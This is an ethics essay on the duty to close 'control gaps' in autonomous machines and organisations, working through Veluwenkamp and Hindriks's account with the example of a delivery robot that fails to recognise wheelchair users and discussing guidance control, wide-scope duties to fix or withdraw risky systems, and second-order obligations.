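# The duty to close control gaps in autonomous systems

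## What is a control gap?

A control gap exists when an agent has less control over its own conduct than morality requires. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp 2023) introduced the term in the ethics of technology for machines that act without supervision, such as self-driving cars. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024) then applied it to companies and other organisations. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp hold that there is a duty to close control gaps, so that the risk to other people stays within morally acceptable limits.

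Suppose a firm runs small delivery robots on city pavements. Each robot carries parcels from a depot to a customer's door without anyone watching or steering it. It reliably detects people on foot and brakes for them in good time. But the engineers trained its recognition software on footage with very few wheelchairs, so the robot often classifies a wheelchair user as a fixed object, like a bench, and continues across their path, though it has not hit anyone so far.

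Something is plainly wrong with this robot, but it is harder to say what. It has no ill will, it runs exactly as programmed, and it has not yet caused any harm that someone could complain of. To identify the fault, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish between kinds of agent and use an idea of control from the literature on free will.

### Minimal agents and moral agents

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a machine autonomous if it decides and acts without human oversight or intervention, and semi-autonomous if it can do so only in some situations. Their example of a semi-autonomous machine is a sophisticated drone that finds its own way through certain environments but cannot set its own goals. The distinction is not sharp. The delivery robot does not choose its addresses, but self-driving cars do not choose their destinations either, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list them among their standard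 examples of autonomous machines. They also grant that fully autonomous machines that work well across a wide range of areas are rare, if any exist. The robot counts as autonomous because no human can intervene when a wheelchair comes round the corner.

A minimal agent has states that are about something, such as beliefs, desires or intentions, and it can reason, decide and act on its own. A moral agent can also respond to moral considerations in its decisions and actions. Most adults are moral agents, but young children are not yet, or not fully. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks adopt the working assumptions that machines are minimal agents and organisations are moral agents, and they acknowledge that both are open to dispute. The word "belief" can be read loosely when applied to a machine. A delivery robot, for example, uses information about its surroundings to pursue a goal, but it cannot weigh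 the risk of hurting a wheelchair user as a reason.

People can be operators or enablers of agents like these. Operators contribute directly to an agent's decisions and actions, as teachers do in a school or police officers in a police force. Enablers make the agent's operation possible. They include designers, software engineers, manufacturers, and the regulators who decide whether and where a machine may run. An organisation has both operators and enablers, but an autonomous machine has only enablers. The delivery robot's enablers include the engineers who chose the training footage and the city officials who allowed it onto the pavement.

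Responsibility also comes in two forms. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to see to it that something happens, while the outcome is still open. Backward-looking responsibility concerns what someone did or failed to do, once the matter is closed, and it makes that person a candidate for praise or blame. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, draw on the political theorist Robert Goodin to explain what "seeing to it" involves. The responsible person has to make sure that a process is under way to bring about the result, check from time to time that it still works, and step in when it doesn't. The result alone does not show whether they met this responsibility, because it may be due to good or bad luck. For example, an engineer with a forward-looking responsibility for the robot's braking has not met it merely because the robot has hit nobody so far.

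### Guidance control

Moral agents have what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call moral control, the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They model it on the "guidance control" that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described in their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Fischer and Ravizza asked what sort of control a person must have over an action to be morally responsible for it. They reject the natural answer that the person must have had the power to do something else.

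Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, uses a pair of cars to distinguish two kinds of control. In the first car, the steering is sound, and a driver who wants to turn right guides the car round the corner. He could have gone left. In the second, the steering has a hidden fault that would make the car veer right if he tried to go any other way. He never tries, so the fault has no effect, and he guides this car round the corner exactly as he guided the first. In both cars he has guidance control, which a driver whose sneeze jerked the wheel to the right would lack. Only in the sound car does he also have regulative control, the power to guide the car somewhere else. John Locke made a similar point about a man who stays in a room voluntarily, unaware that the door is locked and he could not have left.

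One can object that the driver could still have decided, or tried, to turn left. Fischer responds with a kind of case that Harry Frankfurt devised. Someone is ready to interfere with a person's brain at the first inclination to choose differently. The person never has that inclination, so nobody interferes, and the person deliberates and acts in the ordinary way. Fischer finds it very plausible that this person is responsible. In his view, moral responsibility depends on how the action actually came about, and any remaining alternatives are "flickers of freedom", too slight to ground it.

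If Fischer is right, a lack of alternatives would not by itself deprive the delivery robot of the control that responsibility requires. On his account, that control depends on whether the process that produces the robot's movements responds to reasons. People who say that a programmed device controls nothing because it could not have done otherwise would therefore be making the wrong objection.

Fischer and Ravizza's account of such a process has three parts. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) details the two that concern reasons, receptivity and reactivity.

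Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons. Someone who buys a $50 ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic is receptive to at least one reason if she would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy. This test changes the facts but holds fixed the way in which she came to buy the ticket, which Fischer and Ravizza call the "mechanism". If she would have seen that $5 million is too much but not that $6 million is, nobody could make sense of her. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require that the cases in which she recognises a reason form an understandable pattern, and that some of the reasons be moral ones.

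Reactivity is the capacity to turn a recognised reason into a choice and then into an action. Here they require much less. There need only be one possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent does otherwise for that reason. They argue that reactivity is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to all of them.

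The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Hypnosis or secret brain stimulation could leave a person with a process that responds well to reasons but belongs to somebody else. On Fischer's view, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for the actions that result from it, which they do by holding certain beliefs about their agency and its effects in the world. He admits that many philosophers resist both this claim and the one about reactivity, but thinks his main conclusions would hold without either.

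Todd and Tognazzini have a counterexample that closely resembles the case of the delivery robot. Tony slaps someone in the face to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except, inexplicably, the pain of this victim. He seems to meet the conditions for guidance control, because he recognises reasons in a regular enough pattern overall and can act on the reasons he recognises. Yet it seems wrong to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see. If Fischer and Ravizza replied that so odd a pattern is not understandable, then Tony would not be responsible for slapping anyone, even people whose pain he does recognise. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that the account must at least require an ability to recognise the reason actually present.

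Their puzzle concerns blame, and nobody proposes to blame the robot, but the same structure applies here. A robot can perform well on average because it brakes correctly for nearly everyone, yet still fail to do so for the person in the wheelchair. Any useful standard of control for machines has to account for this kind of local failure.

### The definition

The idea of a control gap came out of a dispute about blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for what it does. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon took part in a war crime. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp replied that there is no responsibility gap and that the real problem is inadequate control over the machine.

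In 2023 Veluwenkamp and Hindriks wrote that a machine should emulate *guidance* control, but by 2024 they had changed this to *moral* control. They explain in a footnote that they prefer to stay neutral on what kind of control moral responsibility requires. Given Tony, and given Fischer's own readiness to amend his theory, that seems prudent. There is arguably another reason for the change, which they do not give. Fischer and Ravizza's conditions set a threshold for responsibility, and the threshold for reactivity is very low, since an agent only has to react to a sufficient reason in one scenario. A driver who has had far too much to drink might still pull over for a police car with its lights flashing, so he may well have guidance control and still drive dangerously. A standard for safe conduct needs to allow for degrees of control, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do speak of the degree of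 moral control that an agent has.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define an agent as having a control gap if, and only if, its actual causal control "falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate". Causal control is the control that the agent really has over what it does and brings about. The definition thus compares two rather different things, a power over events and an ability to respond to reasons. One way to compare them is to ask what conduct each would produce in the same setting. They also put the point in terms of risk, by saying that an agent has a control gap exactly when it poses a risk to others that is morally unacceptable for an agent of its type. The definition leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

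Veluwenkamp and Hindriks first illustrate a control gap with a drunk driver, a case that involves no autonomous system. Alcohol has dulled his ability to recognize the reasons that bear on his driving, such as a cyclist ahead, and to act on them in time. When he gets into the car, he has less moral control than he should have and exposes everyone on the road to excessive risk. He has a control gap even if he gets home without an accident. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks contrast him with a sober driver who has an accident without any negligence or recklessness, perhaps because the sun was in her eyes. Her accident may be terrible, but it is blameless, so they place it within the range of acceptable risk, and she has no control gap.

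Another of their examples is a company whose management structure has not kept up with its rapid growth. They give it only a sentence or two, so to fill in the details, suppose the delivery firm began with twelve people in one room, where a complaint about a robot reached the engineer across the table. It now has nine hundred employees in four cities. Wheelchair users who report near misses reach a call centre, which files their reports under customer experience, and no engineer reads them. Even if every employee is conscientious, the firm has lost some of its ability to recognise moral reasons. If the reports do reach a safety team, but nobody on the team has the authority to take a robot off the street, the firm recognises the reason but cannot act on it.

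### What "emulate" adds

The drunk driver and the company should *have* more moral control than they do. The robot cannot have any as long as it is a minimal agent, so the definition needs the words "or emulate". Without them, if machines incapable of moral control are not agents that should have it, no machine could have a control gap, however dangerous it was. If machines should have it anyway, every machine would have the largest possible gap, and a robot that braked faultlessly for everybody would have as large a gap as the one that drives at wheelchairs.

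To emulate moral control is to behave as if one had it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want people to build machines that act as if they were responsive to moral reasons, at whatever level the setting requires. The robot's software has to classify a person in a wheelchair as someone to brake for, which stands in for receptivity. The robot also has to brake soon enough, on wet paving as well as dry, which stands in for reactivity. A robot that detected every wheelchair but stopped a metre too late would also have a control gap, though it would need a different repair. Ownership seems to have no counterpart here, because Fischer ties it to an agent's beliefs about itself, and such beliefs in a robot would not make pedestrians safer.

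Emulation does not make the robot a moral agent, and the robot deserves no moral credit for braking for everyone. Emulation is also likely to be narrower than the real ability. A person who has never seen a wheelchair would still recognize that someone was sitting in it and could get hurt. The robot has only the patterns it learned in training, and its enablers have to anticipate the situations those patterns don't cover. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give an example of this kind of gap, a machine whose makers have not designed or trained it properly for certain unexpected events.

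A control gap can exist for a long time before anyone notices. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a gap latent when it has not yet led to an accident or a mistake. The delivery robot has never had a collision, but it has a latent gap on every trip through the city. Whether a gap exists also depends on where the robot operates, because some settings require an agent to have more control than others. The same robot with the same software might have no control gap in a fenced warehouse that no wheelchair user ever enters.

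## Is there a duty to close control gaps?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that there is a duty to make sure that no agent has a control gap. They call it the duty of moral control and describe the argument for it as straightforward. It takes them only a few lines, and they leave one step unstated. Written out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. An agent with a control gap poses a higher risk to others than is morally acceptable for an agent of its type.
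2. Control gaps also tend to produce accidents for which someone is to blame.
3. It is therefore wrong for control gaps to exist.
4. If it is wrong for something to exist, whoever can prevent or remove it has a duty to do so.
5. There is therefore a duty to avoid control gaps and to resolve any that arise.

Premise 4, the unstated step, is too broad. A loose boulder above a mountain path puts people at unacceptable risk, but a hiker who could move it with an afternoon's work does not obviously have a duty to do so. The delivery firm differs from the hiker because it built the robot and sends it out every morning. The argument can rest on a narrower principle, which already applies to dog owners and lorry drivers: anyone who creates or sustains a danger to others must keep the risk within acceptable limits.

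The problem with the premise about blame is circularity. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain that enablers are to blame for an accident caused by a control gap because they failed to fulfil the duty of moral control, so the blame cannot also be evidence for that duty. One could instead blame the enablers for ordinary negligence, but then the argument would rest on the duty not to be negligent.

The argument is better off without this premise. A control gap exposes people to more risk than is acceptable, and those who create a danger must keep it within acceptable limits. Together these claims yield the duty, and they also explain why a latent gap already breaches it, since the exposure happens on every trip. (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks draw as well on a principle of Robert Goodin's from 2012, that people with a duty should see to it that they are in a position to fulfil it, but they use it to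 explain what kind of duty this is.)

### The "should" in the definition

A critic could say that the argument is pointless because the definition of a control gap refers to the moral control that an agent *should* have or emulate. If "should" expresses a duty, saying that a robot has a control gap already implies that somebody ought to have given it more control. "Control gaps ought to be closed" would then be true by definition, as "murder is wrong" is if "murder" means wrongful killing. Nobody could deny that statement, but it wouldn't help anyone work out which killings are wrong.

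But "should" does not always express a duty. When people say that a clock should keep time or that a kitchen knife should be sharp, they are stating a standard for things of that kind, and they don't suppose that clocks and knives owe anybody anything. A minimal agent cannot owe anything either, so when Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write that a robot should emulate moral control, they must be stating a standard too. A thing can fall short of a standard, as a blunt knife does, without anyone having a duty to improve it. The robot's shortfall therefore doesn't establish a duty by itself, and the reason to infer one is the danger to other people. The critic has a better case in the example of the drunk driver, because the control he should have is most naturally the control he has a duty to have.

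Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's earlier statement of the view, from 2023, partly answers the objection. They start from risk and hold that builders should give autonomous machines a morally acceptable level of it. A machine that misses this standard has a control gap, and the shortfall in control follows from that. The standard therefore has some content that does not depend on the word "control". Yet "morally acceptable" is a moral term too. If a risk is unacceptable if and only if nobody may impose it, the duty not to impose it follows immediately, and the critic can raise the same objection about acceptable risk.

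*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical scheme for certifying AI systems. A public process first sets the failure rate that society accepts for a given use, and a later stage tests whether the system stays within it. Nobody can infer this rate from the system's behaviour or derive it from the training data, and the developer does not choose it. The paper compares this with the engineering standard IEC 61508, which requires engineers to set the level of safety before they design the system, because that level determines what evidence they will need.

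Suppose a city follows this procedure and decides that a delivery robot may hit at most one in every ten million pedestrians it meets. Testers can then determine whether a particular robot exceeds that rate, but their finding does not by itself imply that anyone has a duty. If the city set the limit far too high to please the delivery firm, a robot could pass the test and still have a control gap, because the definition refers to morally acceptable risk, not to the risk an authority has accepted. What makes a limit right is a question for theories of acceptable risk.

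The critic is therefore partly right. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply a duty that most people already accept, the duty not to impose unacceptable risks, to the people who build and deploy machines. They do not derive a duty from morally neutral facts. The application is still informative because it places the wrong before any accident, extends it to engineers and regulators far from the scene, and directs attention to what the machine can do rather than to any single thing it did.

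### Do control gaps and unacceptable risk always go together?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat having a control gap as equivalent to posing an unacceptable risk, a view they generalise from the examples of a drunk driver and a sober one. If either could occur without the other, the duty would cover some harmless machines and miss some dangerous ones.

A hospital robot that lifts patients out of bed might register every wince and request to stop, and adjust its movements accordingly. If its arm joints were loose, it might still sometimes drop someone. Such a robot would seem to emulate a response to moral reasons very well, but it would be too dangerous to use. It would also seem to pass Fischer and Ravizza's tests of receptivity and reactivity, since it registers a regular pattern of reasons, including moral ones, and can act on them.

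One reply is that a robot's loose joints are themselves a moral reason not to lift. A surgeon who develops a tremor ought to put down the scalpel. If she keeps operating, she is ignoring the most important reason she has, however attentive she is to the patient. A lifting robot that fully emulated moral control would likewise refuse to lift. This reply works only for clumsiness that the agent could detect. If the fault is a hairline crack that no sensor picks up, the equivalence still holds, but because the definition measures *causal* control. A robot whose arm may give way has less power over what it brings about than the task demands, whichever reasons it recognises.

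The crack also shows a weakness in the reasoning about the sober driver. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a blameless accident falls within the range of acceptable risk. But they also count non-culpable ignorance as an excuse, so an accident can be blameless just because nobody could have known about the danger. If no inspection could have found the crack, nobody is to blame when the patient falls, but anyone who had known about it would have kept the robot away from patients. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that risk depends on the evidence available at the time, but then the hospital would create a control gap by discovering the crack. It seems more natural to say that the gap was already there and was nobody's fault.

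Other risks have nothing to do with an agent's conduct. If a delivery robot's battery is liable to catch fire while the robot is switched off, the robot poses an unacceptable risk. Taken literally, the equivalence implies that the robot therefore has a control gap, which is an odd way to describe a faulty battery. The equivalence should cover only the risks that an agent poses through what it does.

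Consider a machine that responds to no moral reasons, such as a robot the weight of a paperback that dusts library shelves at night. It cannot tell a hand from a bookend, but it does no damage when it bumps into a hand. It emulates no moral control, yet it has no control gap, because it does not need to emulate any in that setting. The equivalence holds here, but only because the control an agent should emulate depends on the harm it could do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept this dependence, since they allow enablers to fulfil the duty by reducing the control an agent needs. One might then suspect that "control gap" just means "too risky" and that referring to moral reasons adds nothing.

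A small change to the example suggests otherwise. If the dusting robot had a camera and uploaded pictures of whatever readers had left on their desks, it still could not injure anyone, but it would wrong the readers because nothing in its software stands in for a concern with privacy. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that control gaps can result in ethical violations as well as harm, so "risk" has to include the risk of wronging people. If it meant only the probability and severity of injury, the camera robot would have a control gap without posing an unacceptable risk, and the equivalence would fail.

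The notion of control also helps identify what to fix, which a risk figure does not. Two robots may hit pedestrians equally often, one because it cannot recognise them and the other because the firm's staff have no way to stop it. Veluwenkamp's later paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), puts more emphasis on this point. It proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two others. "Epistemic responsibility gaps" concern the difficulty of finding out who is to blame, and "control misalignments" concern whether control over an artificial agent is distributed in the right way.

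With these adjustments, the equivalence is defensible. An agent has a control gap if and only if its own conduct poses an unacceptable risk of harming or wronging others, provided that its causal control includes the state of its brakes and joints as well as its software.

### Reducing a gap, closing it and not deploying

Suppose a delivery robot should have at most a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a wheelchair user it meets, but its actual chance is one in a thousand. After a year of retraining, the engineers reduce it to one in a hundred thousand, which is a hundred times lower but still ten times too high. If their duty was to *reduce* the gap, they have fulfilled it. If it was to *close* the gap, they have not. If it was *not to deploy* a robot with a gap, the firm breaches it whenever it sends the robot out.

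A duty only to reduce the gap would be too weak, because the firm could satisfy it with modest improvements while wheelchair users went on bearing a risk that nobody should impose on them. A duty to close the gap has the right target, but perhaps nobody can close it. If "closing" means improving the robot, a firm that scrapped its fleet would have failed in its duty, which is absurd. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks escape this result by describing a duty to "avoid or resolve" control gaps. Scrapping the fleet avoids the gap, because a robot that never leaves the depot poses no risk through its conduct.

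Their duty is therefore easiest to understand as a choice: *close the gap or do not deploy*. Philosophers would call this a wide-scope duty, because the "ought" governs the whole alternative. Let O mean "it ought to be the case that", let D mean that the firm deploys the robot, and let G mean that the robot has a control gap:

- Wide scope: O(not-D or not-G)
- Narrow scope: if D, then O(not-G)

On the narrow-scope version, a firm whose robots are already on the pavement has a duty to close the gap, and withdrawing the robots would not fulfil it. On the wide-scope version, the firm can comply by either closing the gap or withdrawing the robots. But if the gap cannot be closed, the wide-scope version requires the firm to keep the robots off the street, because O(not-D) follows from O(not-D or not-G) and the impossibility of not-G.

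Deploying a machine has to include continuing to run it, or a firm could escape the duty by launching early. Sometimes, though, a firm can neither close the gap nor safely stop the machine. If the engineers learn of the fault while a robot is halfway across a junction, stopping it immediately may be the most dangerous thing they could do. They should then keep the risk as low as they can until the robot is out of the way, so the duty to reduce a gap still applies as a temporary measure.

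Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, they argue that the person in charge of such a system should set out in advance the rules and values it must follow and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back. The system must let that person express the rules as reasons, check its conduct against them and revise them. They conclude that deploying a high-risk system is impermissible until technology can meet these demands. They also treat the decision whether to deploy as part of the overseer's obligation rather than a separate one, as it is under the wide-scope duty. Their test differs, however, because it depends on whether someone can properly oversee the system and not directly on how much risk it poses.

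Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the name fatalism to the view that autonomous machines must never be deployed, and they find it in Sparrow's paper on killer robots. They object that fatalists assume the risks are bound to be too high. Fatalists accept the wide-scope duty, "close the gap or do not deploy", and add that nobody can ever close the gap. This addition is an empirical claim. It is false as a claim about all machines in all settings, as the dusting robot and the delivery robot in its fenced warehouse illustrate. It may be true of a particular machine in a particular place, and the fatalist is then right that the machine must not be deployed there.

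This does not answer Sparrow's worry that nobody could be held responsible for a war crime committed by a machine, which would remain even if the machine were very safe. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks must rely on their separate argument against responsibility gaps to address it. MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke (2025), in *Responsibility before freedom*, also make responsibility the condition, but do not conclude that all such machines must be given up. In their view, nothing should have freedom of action unless it can recognise others' right to the same freedom and can be blamed or punished for violating that right. Machines fail this test, so MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke turn to the users who employ a machine for their own goals.

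MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke also object that the idea of a control gap would make a machine admissible as soon as it made fewer mistakes than a human. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny this, because the standard for machines may be higher than the standard for people. A self-driving car could then drive better than the average human and still have a control gap.

### Can anyone owe control they do not have?

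People cannot have a duty to do what they cannot do. If Matthias is right that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for its behaviour, then it seems nobody can have a duty to control it properly either.

Van de Poel and Sand think it is too much to ask that a person with a forward-looking responsibility be able to ensure the result whatever happens. She would need a second method in reserve in case something blocked the first, which amounts to regulative control. The director of a bus company, for example, is responsible for the safety of its passengers even though she cannot prevent a storm or a terrorist attack. She has to see to it that the company hires qualified drivers, tells them to drive safely, buys sound vehicles and maintains them.

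Van de Poel and Sand instead propose two conditions. The person must know at least one feasible process that leads to the result, and she must be able to monitor that process and intervene so that it produces the result under normal circumstances. These conditions fit Goodin's account of "seeing to it" as supervising a process. The person need not bring about the result by her own action, and she has some freedom in how she achieves it. They therefore prefer to call this a responsibility rather than a duty, a word they reserve for specific actions.

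An engineer at the delivery firm can meet these conditions without controlling any of the robot's movements. She needs a way to retrain and test it that usually works, reports of what happens on the street, and the power to recall the robots. Baum and colleagues reason similarly about a research leader whose software assistant handles dozens of messages an hour. She has given up control over each message, so she should be judged on whether she gave the assistant suitable instructions and reviewed its conduct as often as the risks required.

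On this account, people can fulfil their responsibility and still not get the result. The hospital, for example, may have done everything that "seeing to it" requires and still have a robot with a cracked joint. This is hard to reconcile with Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's claim that a control gap in an artificial agent must be due to some failure by its enablers.

If the engineers know of no process that would close the gap, they lack the control that a responsibility for closing it would require. But the wide-scope duty also lets them leave the robot switched off, and they nearly always have control over that. A firm's inability to control what the robot learns is therefore a good reason for not having fixed it, but not for having deployed it.

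Van de Poel and Sand go further and argue that responsibility sometimes comes before control. Their example is a woman who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood. She has no power over speed limits or traffic lights, and it would be unreasonable for others to hold her responsible for them, since they are the job of civil servants or the city council. When those officials fail to act, she takes responsibility herself and gains the control she lacked by putting up warning signs, organising her neighbours or running for the council. Van de Poel and Sand consider this reasonable as long as she has good grounds to believe that she can find a process that works and gain enough control to supervise it.

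By itself, this gives a permission and not a duty. Van de Poel and Sand compare taking responsibility to making a promise. Taking responsibility is usually voluntary, and often praiseworthy beyond what morality requires. It can also be a mistake, because the new commitment may crowd out older ones and new means of control can bring new dangers, as attempts to engineer the climate might. They allow that it can become a duty, and list three considerations that count towards one: how serious and urgent the situation is, whether the person has or could acquire a special ability to deal with it, and how she is connected to the problem, for instance through blame, liability or a position of authority. They doubt that having caused the problem is enough by itself.

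These considerations have no set weights, so they do not settle hard cases. For example, it is unclear whether a volunteer must help because years ago she wrote a small piece of code that the robot now uses. She has some connection to the problem and may be able to help. The delivery firm's duty is clearer, because people may be badly hurt, only the firm has the software and the records, and it chose to put the robots on the pavement. Even so, the firm does not have to find a way to improve the robots' poor recognition of wheelchairs. It may pursue or drop that research, as long as it keeps the robots indoors in the meantime.

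The position changes when withdrawal is no longer possible. Suppose the firm published the robot's software, thousands of people installed it on their own machines, and nobody can recall the copies. The firm now lacks control because it published the software. Gong (2025) would assign responsibility for the bad results to people who voluntarily used "prerequisite control" in a way that left the situation uncontrolled and who expected to benefit from doing so. Gong's proposal concerns responsibility for outcomes, but similar reasoning supports a duty to regain control, since people should not be able to cancel a duty by making themselves unable to fulfil it. Van de Poel and Sand's considerations also support this duty.

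The firm must then at least try, for example by writing a correction and finding the people who need it. Van de Poel and Sand mention a "responsibility to try" for matters that may stay beyond control, but add that it is unreasonable to keep treating a patient whom nothing can save. If the firm can no longer reach any copy of the software, it has nothing left to try, and its breach of duty was its decision to publish.

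## How does this duty relate to first-order duties?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that the duty of moral control depends on first-order duties. Moral control is an ability that an agent needs before it can act well, so they call the duty to secure it a "meta-obligation", or second-order obligation. It is a duty to ensure that the agent is in a position to fulfil its first-order obligations. A driver's duty not to drink before she sets out is dependent in the same way. Her duty to brake for a cyclist is first-order, because it concerns how she treats somebody else. Drinking before she drives is wrong only because it will leave her unable to brake in time.

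In the simplest case, the principle behind this involves one agent and two times. Let S be the agent, A an action, and t1 a time before t2:

- If S ought to do A at t2, then S ought at t1 to see to it that S can do A at t2.

This wording has a loophole if "ought" implies "can", as many philosophers hold. On that view, nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so a driver who is too drunk at nine o'clock to brake in time has no duty at nine to do so. The principle would then require nothing of her at seven, and she could cancel her duty by drinking.

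One way out is to deny that "ought" implies "can". Ordinary people seem willing to do so. Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, ran eight experiments in which people repeatedly attributed moral obligations to someone who was unable to fulfil them. But these results concern how people judge, and philosophers who accept the slogan could reply that people judge wrongly. It is safer to reword the principle so that it works either way:

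- If S's own activity will create a need for S to do A at t2, then S ought at t1 to see to it that S can do A at t2, or else to refrain from the activity.

Drivers must stay fit to brake or not drive, because driving creates the need to brake, whereas people walking beside a lake do not have to train as lifeguards, because their walking does not make anyone drown.

The word "can" is also too weak. Suppose the delivery firm could run its robots safely if a team reviewed every near miss within the hour. It has the staff to do this, but everyone knows that the managers will move the team to other work by spring, so the firm can keep the robots safe but won't. Immerman, in *Does Ought Imply Ought Ought?*, discusses a stronger principle, that people who have an obligation ought to *ensure that they fulfil it*. For example, someone who ought to walk the dog this afternoon and is likely to forget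 should set an alarm.

Immerman applies this principle to a much-discussed case in which Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off, which is the worst outcome. Immerman argues that the professor has no obligation to write the review if nothing he does now can ensure that he writes it. If he can bind himself, for instance by promising a large sum to a charity he loathes if he fails, he may accept, but he ought to bind himself as well. The delivery firm could do something similar by having the software stop the whole fleet whenever the reviews lapse.

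If the firm will not bind itself, it should choose something less ambitious. Smith (1976), in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, defends a character in an Iris Murdoch novel who urges people to perform "the lower act which one can manage and sustain" instead of a higher act they would bungle. Running slow robots on two quiet streets may be a lower act than running a fast service across the city, but the firm's duty depends on what it will actually sustain.

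### Where the idea comes from

Ruth Barcan Marcus, in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), used a second-order principle to defend the view that moral dilemmas are real. Greenspan (1983) explains Marcus's view with the example of a doctor whose two patients equally need his attention. He really ought to save each of them, though he cannot save both. Marcus counts a moral code as consistent if people could obey all its rules in some possible world, so the doctor's code is consistent because his patients could have fallen ill on different days. The code can still guide action if it contains a second-order principle that directs people to avoid such conflicts. The doctor might, for example, have arranged for a colleague to be on call.

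Marcus's doctor can save either patient but not both, so his two duties conflict. A control gap can arise with a single duty, because a robot that cannot recognise wheelchairs would fail to brake for them even if it had nothing else to do. In both cases, the time to act is earlier, before the patients fall ill or the robot leaves the depot.

Philosophers of technology have extended Marcus's principle beyond avoiding conflicts. Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and Van de Poel (2011) argue in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* that ethics can be a source of new technology as well as a constraint on it, because technology can help resolve moral dilemmas. People suffer from moral overload when they lack the resources to meet all their obligations. *What Do We Have to Lose?* gives the example of a man who believes he ought to join a protest in the United States but cannot afford the flight.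 When people leave an obligation unfulfilled, something of it remains, which philosophers call moral residue. Van den Hoven and his co-authors see this residue as a reason to change the world so that people can meet all their obligations next time.

A lecture from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, gives smart electricity meters as one example. Detailed readings can help a household and its supplier save energy, but they also reveal when the house is empty. Without a technical improvement, the supplier has to choose between sustainability and privacy. A meter that calculated the bill inside the house and sent only the total could offer more of both. PDH Academy's *Engineering Ethics* (2014), a course for working engineers, includes a test question on this kind of progress, in which technical innovation expands what people can do.

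Jeroen van den Hoven had already proposed a related idea for people who work with computers. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development* he observes that computers let people do things they could not have done otherwise, and that whole workplaces come to depend on them. An official who uses software to help decide benefit claims may have no way to check its advice while a claimant is waiting, and by then it is too late to do much about bad advice. In 1998 van den Hoven introduced the term "meta-task responsibility", which builds on Robert Goodin's notion of responsibility for a task. On this view the official is responsible both for her decisions and for ensuring that she can make them properly, which may mean refusing to work with untested software.

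Goodin's "Excused by the Unwillingness of Others?" (2012), which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks name as their inspiration, is about people who use others' unwillingness as an excuse. Suppose it takes four people to lift a fallen tree off a road, and one stays at home because he expects the others not to turn up. If people who have an obligation should make sure they can fulfil it, he has given up too soon, because he could have telephoned the other three.

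Holly Smith's later work concerns a similar duty, the duty to inform oneself before acting. In "Culpable Ignorance" (1983) she describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He did not know of the danger, but would have known if he had read his medical journal. Like the duty of moral control, the duty to read the journal must be fulfilled in advance and matters because of what happens later, but it secures knowledge rather than an ability.

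The comparison also shows that a firm could evade the duty of moral control by not looking for gaps. In "The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting" (2014), Smith argued that some theories cannot properly explain why people must gather information. These theories make duties depend on the agent's own beliefs, and they consist of rules, such as not injuring people, rather than a requirement to produce the best results. Under such a theory, someone who never looks into a danger may break no rule, given what she believes. Similarly, a delivery firm that never tests how its robots respond to wheelchairs has no evidence of a gap. The duty of moral control must therefore include a duty to look for gaps, or careless firms would have fewer duties than careful ones.

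The two duties differ in whether the person who has the duty is also the one who will later act. The doctor who ought to read the journal will also treat the baby, but a robot cannot look for its own blind spots out of a sense of duty, so somebody else has to look for them.

### Whose first-order duties?

All of these sources begin with a person who has duties and ask what that person should do beforehand. In the case of the delivery robot, the engineers owe the second-order duty but the robot does the driving. Let E be an enabler and M a machine. The principle would then have to be:

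- If M ought to do A at t2, then E ought at t1 to see to it that M can do A at t2.

The switch from one agent to two is not a serious problem by itself. A hospital director ought to see to it that surgeons have sterile instruments, although she performs no operations. But the surgeons have duties to their patients, whereas a minimal agent such as the delivery robot has no duties to anyone. If M is the robot, the condition is never satisfied, so the principle never applies.

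Veluwenkamp and Hindriks seem to run into this difficulty. They write that accidents caused by a control gap can be violations of first-order obligations "that the artificial agent has", but they also hold that only moral agents can bear moral responsibilities, including forward-looking ones. Since they assume that machines are only minimal agents, the robot should have no obligation to violate. Their account works better for a company, which they regard as a moral agent. A company can have obligations to its customers, and its managers can owe it to those customers to keep the company able to fulfil them.

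The most modest repair would be to give the machine *as-if duties*. A robot has an as-if duty to brake for a wheelchair user if a moral agent doing the same job would have a real duty to brake. Engineers can use this idea to turn the duties of a careful human courier into a list of requirements for the robot. But a robot that ignores an as-if duty wrongs nobody, and it is hard to see how an unreal duty could give engineers a real one. For example, a chess program "must" move its king out of check, but nobody has a moral duty to help it do so.

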